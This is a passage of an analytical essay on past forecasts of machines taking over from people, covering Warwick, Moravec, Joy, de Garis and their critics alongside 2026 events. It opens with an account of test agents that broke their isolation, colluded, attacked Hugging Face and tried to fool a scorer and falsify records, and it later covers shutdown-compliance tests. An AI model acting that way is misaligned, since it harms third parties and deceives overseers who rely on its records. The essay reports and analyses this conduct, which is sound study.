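The most serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned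 tasks.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that they believed the scorer would check the records.

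The incident is strong evidence that agents will cooperate to cross clear boundaries for a trivial goal. It supports the idea of instrumental convergence, since access and information helped hundreds of agents with many different tasks. But it is poor evidence for a will to survive. Greenblatt reports that the group recruited "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. A high score apparently mattered more in these agents' decisions than staying switched on. The investigators also did not find that the agents wanted power over people.

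It also recalls Wiener's warning of 1960, because the agents pursued a badly specified goal faster than anyone was checking their work. It is less clear how easily OpenAI could have stopped them earlier. As Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company published its own report the same day, but the independent investigation did not cover how effective its safeguards were. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they stated that they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

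None of these agents came close to taking control of a company, let alone a country. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

### Must rivals hand over decisions or lose?

Warwick's third argument needs no resistance from the machines, because competition does the work:

1. Machines will make some decisions faster and better than people.
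2. A company or army that leaves these decisions to machines will beat one that does not.
3. Every rival must therefore hand over its decisions or lose.
4. In the end, machines will make all the decisions that matter.

His main example was a defence system that launches missiles without human approval. If the enemy had one too, he wrote, the more intelligent system would win, and war would become a chess game between machines "with humans as the pawns". Switching off one's own system during such a war could be fatal. Moravec wrote in 1991 that once robots could do every essential job, machines could run the companies and do the research, and society could work better and better without people.

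Suppose two firms each earn 3 if both keep human approval for important decisions. If only one firm hands these decisions to machines, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both do, they undercut each other's prices and each earns 2. Each firm earns more by handing decisions to machines, whatever the other does, yet both earn less than if neither had done so.

The example also shows how institutions can slow a race. If a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any firm that hands over these decisions, a firm that does so alone earns 2 instead of the 3 it would earn if both kept human approval, so both have a reason to keep it. Stock exchanges similarly halt all trading after a sharp fall in prices, so no firm loses business to a rival by stopping. But the regulator has to catch offenders. If it catches only one in ten, the fine must be more than 10 to have the same effect, far more than either firm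 earns. Software is easier to hide than a factory, and no regulator has authority over rival armies, so Warwick's argument is strongest in war.

The second premise is doubtful even there. A weapon that fires on a false alarm can start a war that neither side wanted, so a careful general has selfish reasons to keep a person in charge of the decision. Machines have the clearest advantage where speed is decisive and mistakes do little harm, but a mistaken nuclear launch would be disastrous.

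The race also depends on how much performance developers must give up for safety. Thorstad argues that the technical methods proposed so far for making agents accept shutdown would make them perform considerably worse, which would tempt rivals to leave these methods out. But GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, both highly capable, were among the most compliant models in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, which suggests that a model can be both capable and compliant, at least with simple requests to stop.

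Members of both parties in the US House of Representatives have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's report on the DeepSeek tests. A national law would bind a country's own companies but not their foreign competitors, so some people also want treaties.

### Too dependent to disconnect

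"Imagine trying to switch off the Internet," Warwick wrote in 1997. He thought it impossible because the internet was too big and people were too dependent on it. His argument runs as follows:

1. People hand more and more essential functions to a network.
2. Eventually, switching it off would do intolerable harm.
3. Nobody will therefore switch it off.
4. As the network becomes more intelligent, people lose control of it altogether.

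Moravec likewise expected robots to become indispensable. He thought that as they made more decisions for themselves, they would "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". He did not explain how making decisions would produce purposes.

Dependence on computers is a better reason than network size why machines might be hard to switch off, and it has grown a great deal since 1997. A hospital or bank that cannot work without its computers could unplug them, but it would have to stop operating. Size alone does not make a network impossible to switch off. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for several days.

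But the fourth step does not follow from the third. A modern city cannot do without electricity either, but its power stations do not control it, because engineers can repair one station while others keep running, and elected officials can change the rules. People lose control only if they also lose these smaller means of correction, so Warwick's argument is incomplete without a reason why they would.

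*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence lets people push back when an institution treats them badly. It is a feedback loop in the cybernetic sense, and it weakens as machines take over the work.

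Suppose taxes on wages provide 80 per cent of a government's income. A general strike then threatens most of its budget, so the government has to listen to the strikers. If automated companies later provide 80 per cent and wages only 20, the same strike threatens at most a fifth of the budget. The citizens have lost much of their bargaining power, even though the government has not become hostile to them and no machine has disobeyed anyone.

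Kulveit et al. add that losses in one area can cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and people may then accept more automation as the political culture changes. Kulveit et al. believe humans could irreversibly lose influence as a result. No AI system has to plan this process, which "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme or powergrab", as Kulveit writes in a passage quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*.

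This argument is much stronger than Warwick's because it explains both why people would give up control and why they might be unable to get it back. It also holds if machines can be intelligent without wanting to rule, because perfectly obedient machines could produce the same outcome if each one served a company or ministry that no longer needed the public.

The best reply is that not all human power comes from work. A retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's, and voters can tax automated companies and share out the proceeds. People who own the machines would also still have power, although this would do little for people who own none. The reply depends mainly on whether political rights can last once the people who hold them have little economic leverage. There is no clear historical evidence on this, because no state has ever been able to do without most of its population.

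*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit et al. assume institutions now serve people well enough for the corrective loops to work. If institutions already serve many people badly, it is hard to say how much influence AI would take away, and reforms meant to preserve the present arrangement may also preserve its faults. The essay also describes a mechanism proposed by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate more to machines because machines are more efficient, lose their skills through lack of practice, and so become less able to resist further delegation. For example, a ministry that dismissed its experts ten years ago would find it hard to overrule its software.

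There is still little evidence for this process. Landymore reports that researchers see signs of "cognitive surrender", especially among students who let an AI tool do their thinking. That finding is about individuals, so it is weak evidence that a state would stop responding to its citizens. A good study would follow institutions over time and record how often staff overrule a machine's recommendations and whether they could still do the work without it.

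David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, nonetheless estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that this could happen even if AI systems faithfully pursued their operators' goals. Other specialists give very different figures for an AI catastrophe, and not all of them mean the same event. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has said 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

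## What did the forecasters think people should do?

The forecasters agreed far more about what was coming than about what people should do. Some wanted to restrict the research, and others hoped to join the machines. Moravec proposed laws to regulate robot companies, but he also welcomed the prospect of robots replacing humanity. De Garis expected a war over whether to build the machines. Several forecasters held two of these positions, which can be compatible, because a person who thinks a takeover is likely may try to delay it and also prepare for it.

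### Giving up dangerous research

Warwick called for an anti-proliferation treaty for intelligent machines. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the fullest case for restriction in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for Wired magazine. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until he met Kurzweil in 1998. He estimated that computers in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described. He had also learned from a career of trying to make software reliable that people overestimate their ability to design things.

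Joy was most troubled by a passage in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued, much as Warwick did about the internet, that people could become too dependent on machines to switch them off. Joy learned who had written the passage only when he turned the page, but he still thought the reasoning had some merit.

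Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but if a machine and all its copies each made one copy a week, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 weeks. Joy also thought that people would need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. A small group, or even one person, could then cause a catastrophe.

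He proposed relinquishment, which meant restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He wanted inspections of laboratories and computer networks, and new protection for trade secrets so that companies could tolerate the inspectors. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He rejected defensive technology as an alternative because he thought any defense strong enough to work would be about as dangerous as the technology it was meant to stop. He did not specify which robotics research would have to end.

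Joy's best precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by international conventions against them in 1972 and against chemical weapons in 1993. The United States had concluded that biological weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could easily copy them, so the research would help its enemies. This precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention but secretly ran a huge weapons programme, and the convention has never had an inspection system. Governments also find it easier to give up a weapon they hardly expect to use than a technology their companies hope to sell.

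Joy acknowledged that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify a ban. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory building a dangerous robot may look like one building a useful one. The transhumanist philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments could not verify a ban on advanced AI, because the same research has harmless uses and is easy to hide. He also expected that scientists who took Joy's oath would face pressure from governments and temptation from profits.

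In one respect, a ban on the most advanced AI would be easier to check than Joy expected. Companies train the largest models in data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts, and inspectors could find facilities that large. But a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, so inspectors would have to act before or during training.

The best-known call for restraint in 2026 was milder than Joy's. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Neither man proposed giving up a line of research. The American government did not want even a slower pace, and the Associated Press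 reported at the end of the month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

### Taxing and regulating robot companies

Moravec did not want to stop the robots, but he thought law could give people more time. In a passage from *Robot* that Joy quotes, he compared people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the two Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies displaced nearly all of those marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, because robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

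Moravec expected that governments could use taxes to support people "in high style" on the products of robot labour, "perhaps for a long while". He thought humanity's main job in the 21st century would be to keep the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that required them to be "nice".

The tax could be very low if production grew enough. If robot companies produced 1,000 times as much as the whole economy does now, a tax of 0.1 per cent would give people as much as they earn today. But if the companies also bid up the price of land and energy a hundredfold, and the price of everything people need rose as much, the tax would have to be 10 per cent. People would then need lawmakers to keep raising the rate against the wishes of the richest organisations in the world.

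Enforcement is the main problem with this plan. A tax inspector would have to understand the accounts of a company run by machines smarter than he is. Existing law also relies on people inside companies who fear prison, refuse orders or talk to the police, and a company staffed by robots would have no such people. Governments might use their own machines as inspectors, but they would then have to supervise those machines.

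Human law would not reach everywhere, either. In an extract from Charles Platt's 1995 Wired profile, kept in Elon University's database of early predictions, Moravec expects machines in space to develop at their own pace, outstrip the ones on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. A mailing-list post by the programmer Hal Finney, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), describes this stage as a temporary stability in which the machines in space leave the Earth alone. Moravec therefore offered supervision only as a way to postpone succession.

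Nobody has tried Moravec's plan, because in 2026 the companies that lawmakers regulate still have human managers. Even ordinary supervision of AI companies is light in the United States. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

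### Joining the machines

Warwick tested a different answer on his own body. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes two implants. The first, in 1998, was a radio identification tag that he carried under the skin of his upper left arm for nine days. Sensors in his department at Reading detected the tag, and doors opened and lights came on as he approached. The tag was not connected to his nerves, so a card in his pocket could have had the same effect.

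The 2002 implant was much more ambitious. Surgeons placed electrodes in the nerves of Warwick's left forearm, and a computer read the signals. When he squeezed his hand at Columbia University in New York, the computer sent the signal over the internet to Reading, 3,400 miles away, where a robotic hand copied the movement. He also used the implant to control an electric wheelchair and the lights in his laboratory. His wife, Irena, agreed to have a similar implant, and his nervous system received a pulse each time she moved her hand.

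This was a real connection between two nervous systems, but it carried very little information. Irena could tell her husband how many times she had moved her hand. Warwick hoped for much more from the technology. He thought people without implants would be unable to communicate with superintelligent machines and would become "some sort of subspecies", much as cows are to people now. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist who had followed his work since 2004, met people who found the work fascinating and engineers who did not think it was real science.

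Warwick also hoped to have a sensor in his brain by 2015. Charles Higgins, a neurobiologist and engineer at the University of Arizona, warned that Warwick might not find a doctor willing to operate on a healthy man. Some patients with a medical need had already received brain implants. In 2006 a team at Brown University reported that a paralysed 25-year-old man had used one to move a computer cursor and a prosthetic arm.

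Medicine has led the field ever since. In January 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its device in its first patient, a paralysed man who used it to control a computer. Later that year a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant could turn attempted speech into text with up to 97 per cent accuracy for a man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. These devices do far more than Warwick's did and can be life-changing for the people who have them. But they restore abilities that most people already have, and they don't enable anyone to keep up with a superhuman machine.

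The brain itself may be the main obstacle. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an article for Scientific American, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, cited a review by the psychologist Thomas Landauer of experiments on how much people remember of what they read, see and hear. Landauer found that nobody took in more than about 2 bits per second for long. At that rate, a person who studied for 12 hours a day would need four years to memorise the works of Shakespeare. If memory is the slow part, a faster cable into the brain would let a person look things up more quickly, but the knowledge would stay in the computer.

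Kurzweil's version of merging avoids this limit by replacing more and more of the brain. In Joy's account of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, people come close to immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. Suppose the biological and artificial parts of a mind each do half of the thinking at first, and the artificial part doubles in power every two years. After 20 years the biological part does about a thousandth of the thinking, and people would seem to have little reason to keep it other than sentiment.

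Joy doubted that people who had transferred themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Both could be right, since people can get used to gradual changes that eventually replace everything they started with.

### Robots as children

Minsky was content with the prospect of complete replacement. He argued that evolution had given people bodies that last long enough to raise children and grandchildren, and brains that learn very slowly. As scientists learned how each part of the brain worked, they would build a better replacement for it. They would not need to copy every detail, because each part of a brain is unaffected by most of what happens inside the smaller parts it depends on. The result could think a million times faster than a person.

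Minsky answered the question in his title, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw no sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them", and preferred Moravec's name for intelligent machines, "mind children".

Moravec had used a similar argument since high school, according to an extract from the Wired profile in the Elon University database. When another student said that no machine could be truly human, he proposed replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same work, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. In another extract at Elon University, he says that people evolved to live in villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but now live in cities of strangers, like animals trained to do circus tricks. He says people could change themselves or build "robot children" better suited to the new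 conditions.

Changing oneself is different from building a successor. If the thought experiment about neurons works, a particular person survives the change into a machine. The robots in Moravec's four generations start out as commercial products, and no one's neurons go into them, so a person who loses a home and livelihood to such a robot does not survive in it. Calling the robot a child does not change this, and the comparison is a poor one because human children do not usually drive their parents out of existence.

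Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair to Moravec's intentions, since he was not urging anyone to kill. But he forecast the end of humanity in its present form and called it the best thing people could hope for. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", because the machines would be too advanced for people to realize what was happening. He also thought the machines would find human activity interesting and remember people as their ancestors. Neither belief answers the moral objection, because a painless takeover would still kill people without their consent.

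Minsky encountered the problem of consent when he informally polled audiences about living much longer. At least three quarters of them seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. This worried him, and he contrasted them with his scientist friends, who could think of uses for many centuries. The polls did not ask about machine successors. Still, if most people do not want even the extra centuries, a small group of enthusiasts cannot speak for humanity when it welcomes machine successors.

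Succession still has distinguished defenders. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government that could decide against it, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last step is close to Warwick's claim that intelligence brings dominance, and it has the same weakness. Even if succession is inevitable, it need not be good, and people can prepare for it or try to delay it without welcoming it.

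### De Garis builds a brain

De Garis, an Australian, worried about these machines while trying to build them. He led a project called CAM-Brain at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. Its original aim, stated in 1993, was to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes his method.

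He thought that a brain was too complicated to design by hand, so he used a form of artificial evolution to design the small circuits, or modules. Each module occupied a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. The program placed neurons at random and grew branches from them to carry signals. A string of code determined where the branches went straight, turned or split. The program then fed signals into the circuit and scored how closely the output matched what the engineers wanted. It tested 30 to 100 circuits in each generation and used the scores to breed the next. This continued for 200 to 600 generations, so a single module could require 60,000 tests.

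An older machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up to 69 minutes to evolve one module. At that speed, a brain of 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. The CAM-Brain Machine, which used chips that software could rewire, was supposed to evolve each module in about a second. It would then connect up to 32,000 modules into a brain of 40 million neurons to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko.

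The modules that de Garis and colleagues reported include one that traced three cycles of a smooth wave and another that halved its input, turning 600 into about 300. These are respectable results for circuits that nobody designed, but halving a number with a module of up to about a thousand neurons is far simpler than what a kitten does. People also had to choose each module's function and decide how to connect the modules. If that took an engineer one hour per module, 32,000 modules would take about 16 working years, however fast the machine was.

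The Australian writer Broderick (2002) reposted de Garis's own account of what happened next as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. The company that built the hardware made four machines. One, priced at half a million dollars, went to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that de Garis had joined in 2000. At first it often cut off the building's power. It worked after a move to better premises, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and by de Garis's account the colleague who had designed the machine switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month and insisted that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

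The machine entered the *Guinness Book of World Records* for 2001 as the most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million artificial neurons, about 7 per cent of the original goal. That figure is the number of neurons the machine could handle and doesn't measure what they could do. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, a report on the company that built the machine, describes the kitten walking only in a simulation on a laptop. De Garis had produced a fast tool for evolving small circuits but had not shown that thousands of them together would form a mind.

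### Cosmists against Terrans

De Garis based his forecast on the physics of computing, not on his own project. In *The Artilect War*, a conference paper that shares its title with his 2005 book, he estimated that the human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections carrying up to 10 bits a second. He then imagined a hand-held device that stores one bit on every atom and switches in a quadrillionth of a second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. That is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate, so he concluded that an artilect, his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than people, would have trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human. But the ratio only compares switching speeds, and he wrote in the same paper that the best supercomputers had nearly reached the brain's rate and were still far from intelligent.

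De Garis had been worried about control since at least 1989, when he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). He expected artilects to experiment on their own structure and keep the changes that worked. People would not be intelligent enough to judge these changes, and the machines' "moral circuits" might change so that they no longer cared about humans, so he thought built-in rules would not hold. A world ban would require a world government, which he did not expect in time, although he thought the danger was a good reason to start one. He also considered sending the builders to a distant planet, but thought the artilects might come back.

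De Garis thought humanity would split into three camps over whether to build artilects. Cosmists want to build them as the next step in evolution, and almost as a religion. Terrans want to forbid them because the machines might exterminate people. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, and believe this would avoid the conflict. De Garis disagreed, because Terrans would see an advanced cyborg as just another artilect. If he is right, Warwick's implants would make the conflict worse.

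In de Garis's scenario, the war starts because the Terrans must attack the Cosmists before artilects exist, since after that it will be too late to defeat the artilects. The Cosmists know this and arm themselves, which gives the Terrans another reason to hurry. De Garis thought that Terrans would be willing to kill a few million people to save billions.

His own forecast undermines that calculation. If a first strike killed 5 million people and was certain to save 8 billion from the artilects, it would save lives on average if the risk of extermination was above about 1 in 1,600. But de Garis expected the strike to fail and to start a war with billions of deaths. If the war killed 3 billion, the risk would have to be above 37 per cent, and the Terrans would also have to be sure of winning. Anyone who believed his forecast would have a strong reason to look for an alternative to a first strike.

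De Garis got the figure of billions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. He gave 1 million for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. On these figures, deaths rose 50-fold to 100-fold in the 130 years to 1940. If they rose as much again by 2070, a major war would kill between 2.5 and 10 billion people. The upper figure is more than the present population of the world, which shows that three wars are a weak basis for predicting a fourth. The graph also gives no probability of such a war.

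*Transhumanism's Dark Side* (Abbott, 2012) quotes the futurist Giulio Prisco's reply that education and civilisation are gradually making people gentler. Prisco was confident that Cosmists, at least, would not start the fighting. That would not rule out the war in de Garis's scenario, because there the Terrans attack first.

De Garis asked his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe people out, and the vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign that the conflict over building them would be bitter. But he also observed that most people, like himself, were highly ambivalent. Such people are unlikely to kill one another over the question, even though they will split about evenly if they have to vote yes or no.

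Some people in 2026 resemble members of de Garis's two camps. Sutton is close to a Cosmist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for an international ban on superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are close to Terrans, though they want governments to enforce the ban by treaty, not by mass killing. De Garis also correctly expected that money and military rivalry would make the technology hard to stop.

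But most of the public argument in 2026 is about how fast to go and who should check the work, and it does not divide neatly into the two camps. Amodei builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world and wants the whole industry to pace itself. Trump opposes slowing down, but he clearly does not want to build godlike machines and hand them the cosmos. Musk fits at least three descriptions, since he develops AI at one company and brain implants at another, and posted "Dario is right" when Amodei published his essay. The lack of two hostile camps today does not prove de Garis wrong, because he did not expect the war until the second half of the century, when robots in every home would have made the question urgent for everyone. But it suggests that people who fear these machines are much harder to tell apart from people who build them than he supposed, and he was an early example of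 someone who did both.

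## What did critics at the time say, and how have their objections held up?

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil and Moravec had both taken the possibility seriously in recent books, which some reviewers had criticized only mildly. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed both books for the New York Times, doubted what they said about consciousness but essentially accepted their technical claims at face value.

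According to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the participants besides Hofstadter, Kurzweil and Moravec were Bill Joy, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza (who both developed programs by imitating evolution), the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake and Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine. Joy, who had just published his case for relinquishment, accepted most of what Kurzweil and Moravec forecast but disagreed with them about whether to let it happen.

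The panel included nobody who thought such machines impossible. Three days later, Mike Linksvayer pointed out on a mailing list that Hofstadter had not invited anyone who believed intelligence requires a biological brain. Some doubts came from the forecasters' own side. In organism.earth's transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a speaker who appears to be Moravec admits the market for mobile robots had been "extremely anemic" because a specialist had to install each one.

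Kelly explains in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that he answered the question one word at a time. He began with "2100", which was only four generations away if a generation lasts 25 years. His method is useful because the title combines claims about whether machines can have minds ("spiritual"), whether they will succeed humans ("replace"), and when ("by 2100"). The best-known critics of the period, John Searle, Jaron Lanier and Rodney Brooks, were not on the panel and disagreed with one another about which of these claims was wrong.

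### Searle's locked room

Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the New York Review of Books in April 1999. He found "a series of conceptual confusions" in the book (quoted in The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*). His main argument was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he had first published in 1980.

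Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large book of rules in English. Somebody pushes a question in Chinese under the door. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and pushes them back. The answers are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he has not understood a word. Searle argued that a computer also manipulates symbols by rule without understanding them, and that the symbols have only the meaning people attach to them. On this view, Deep Blue, unlike Kasparov, was not thinking about chess during their 1997 match.

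In excerpts from his response that a colleague posted in 2001, Kurzweil says Searle's Chinese Room argument implies that the human brain has no understanding either, since no part of its machinery knows what its signals mean. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, called the Chinese Room "hoary" and blamed old philosophical intuitions that conflicted with the new sciences of mind.

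Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, gave the standard answer in more detail. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese, so the whole system might understand it even if Searle, who is one component of the room, does not. Searle had already answered this in 1980 by supposing that he memorised the rule book. The whole system would then be inside his head, and he would still not understand Chinese.

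Intuitions about Searle's Chinese room are unreliable because nobody could operate it. Moravec estimated that a brain does the work of 10¹⁴ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about three million years to match one second of that. It is hard to say what such a system would understand, so Searle did not prove that computers cannot understand, though his opponents did not prove that they can either.

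Better machines cannot settle whether machines understand, because Searle assumed perfect answers from the start. Today's chatbots answer questions in fluent Chinese, as his room did, and philosophers still disagree about whether they understand anything. Tests can measure a more practical kind of understanding. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that large language models, the programs behind these chatbots, learn which word is likely to come next and produce something that sounds like an answer. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using nonexistent functions in Apple's software. Engineers can measure and reduce such errors, but even eliminating them would not answer Searle's question.

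If Searle is right, his objection seriously undermines Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines, because a person who replaced his brain with a computer would leave behind a machine that talked like him but understood nothing. Machines that succeeded humans would also seem much less like their heirs, as Good had already recognized in 1970.

Searle's Chinese room argument does not rule out a takeover. If the slips of paper that come out of the room were orders to an army, and the army obeyed them, the war would be just as real even if nobody in the room understood the orders. Searle tried to address this problem in his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, arguing that a machine without consciousness has no real desires and so cannot be malicious. But a machine can do harm without malice. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without wanting to, and the damage from the agents'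 attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not depend on whether they had real desires.

### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, shared Searle's dislike of treating people as computers. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the belief that patterns of information are the best way to understand all of reality, including people. He did not blame cybernetics itself, and considered Wiener's comparison of a ship's steersman with a thermostat one of the most powerful metaphors anyone had produced. He objected that his colleagues had treated a good metaphor as the only one, and had then concluded that people were nothing more than information and that their experience hardly mattered.

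In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier about experience. No experiment can settle their remaining disagreement, as with Searle's Chinese room argument. Lanier admitted that his refusal to treat computers as beings that deserve empathy rested partly on faith.

He asked readers to judge his technical objection separately. Hardware was doubling in speed about every year and a half, but programmers were not getting much better at writing software. He called this the "Great Shame" of computer science. His new laptop was far faster than the one he had used ten years earlier, yet it took all night to index his files, while the old one had taken an hour.

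One reason is that work often grows faster than the amount of data. A program that compares every file with every other file makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about 50 million for 10,000. A computer ten times as fast would therefore take ten times as long to compare 10,000 files as the old one took to compare 1,000. Another reason is that software is brittle. A small mismatch between two programs can stop both, and the mismatches multiply as programs grow.

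Lanier was directly attacking the idea of an intelligence explosion, which requires somebody to write the first program capable of designing its successor. He thought people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He also didn't expect artificial evolution to do it for them. After more than ten years of research, it had produced some impressive isolated results (de Garis's small circuits are a fair example) but nothing that improved software in general. Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving and software did not, we would end up on "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone maintaining computers.

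Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. Kurzweil emphasised speech recognition, noting in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a $5,000 program in 1985 recognised 1,000 words, whereas a $50 program in 2000 recognised 100,000.

Lanier's argument has held up worst on this point. He assumed that programmers would have to write an intelligent program line by line. Instead, researchers wrote fairly general learning programs that adjusted billions of numbers to fit examples, and these improved as computers became faster and examples more plentiful. Brooks points out that the artificial neurons in today's networks follow a design from about 1960, and that the main method of training them had taken shape by the early 1980s. Moravec had argued in 1976 that enough computing power would make crude methods work. He was largely right in this case, although researchers also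 needed new ways to organise the networks. Programs now write software as well. Even Brooks, who is hard to impress, sees real progress in coding assistants, and Anthropic's claim that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research would have astonished Lanier in 2000.

Lanier was right about brittleness, and the helpdesks he expected now exist. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but also to ask a human for confirmation in some cases. The cars came to more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for help at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also depends on freelance workers, who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

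Lanier also observed that Americans borrowed money they did not need because a simple program would then give them a higher credit score. In his view, people were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart, and he concluded that there was no real difference between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of bad software. Brooks objected that this does not follow, since people's willingness to put up with bad programs does not prevent anyone from writing good ones. Brooks is right, but Lanier's example shows that machines can gain power over people without being intelligent. If every lender relies on the score, a borrower has to satisfy the program, however crude it is. This is a small case of gradual handover, although Lanier was trying to refute the idea that computers would become our masters.

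### Brooks on bodies

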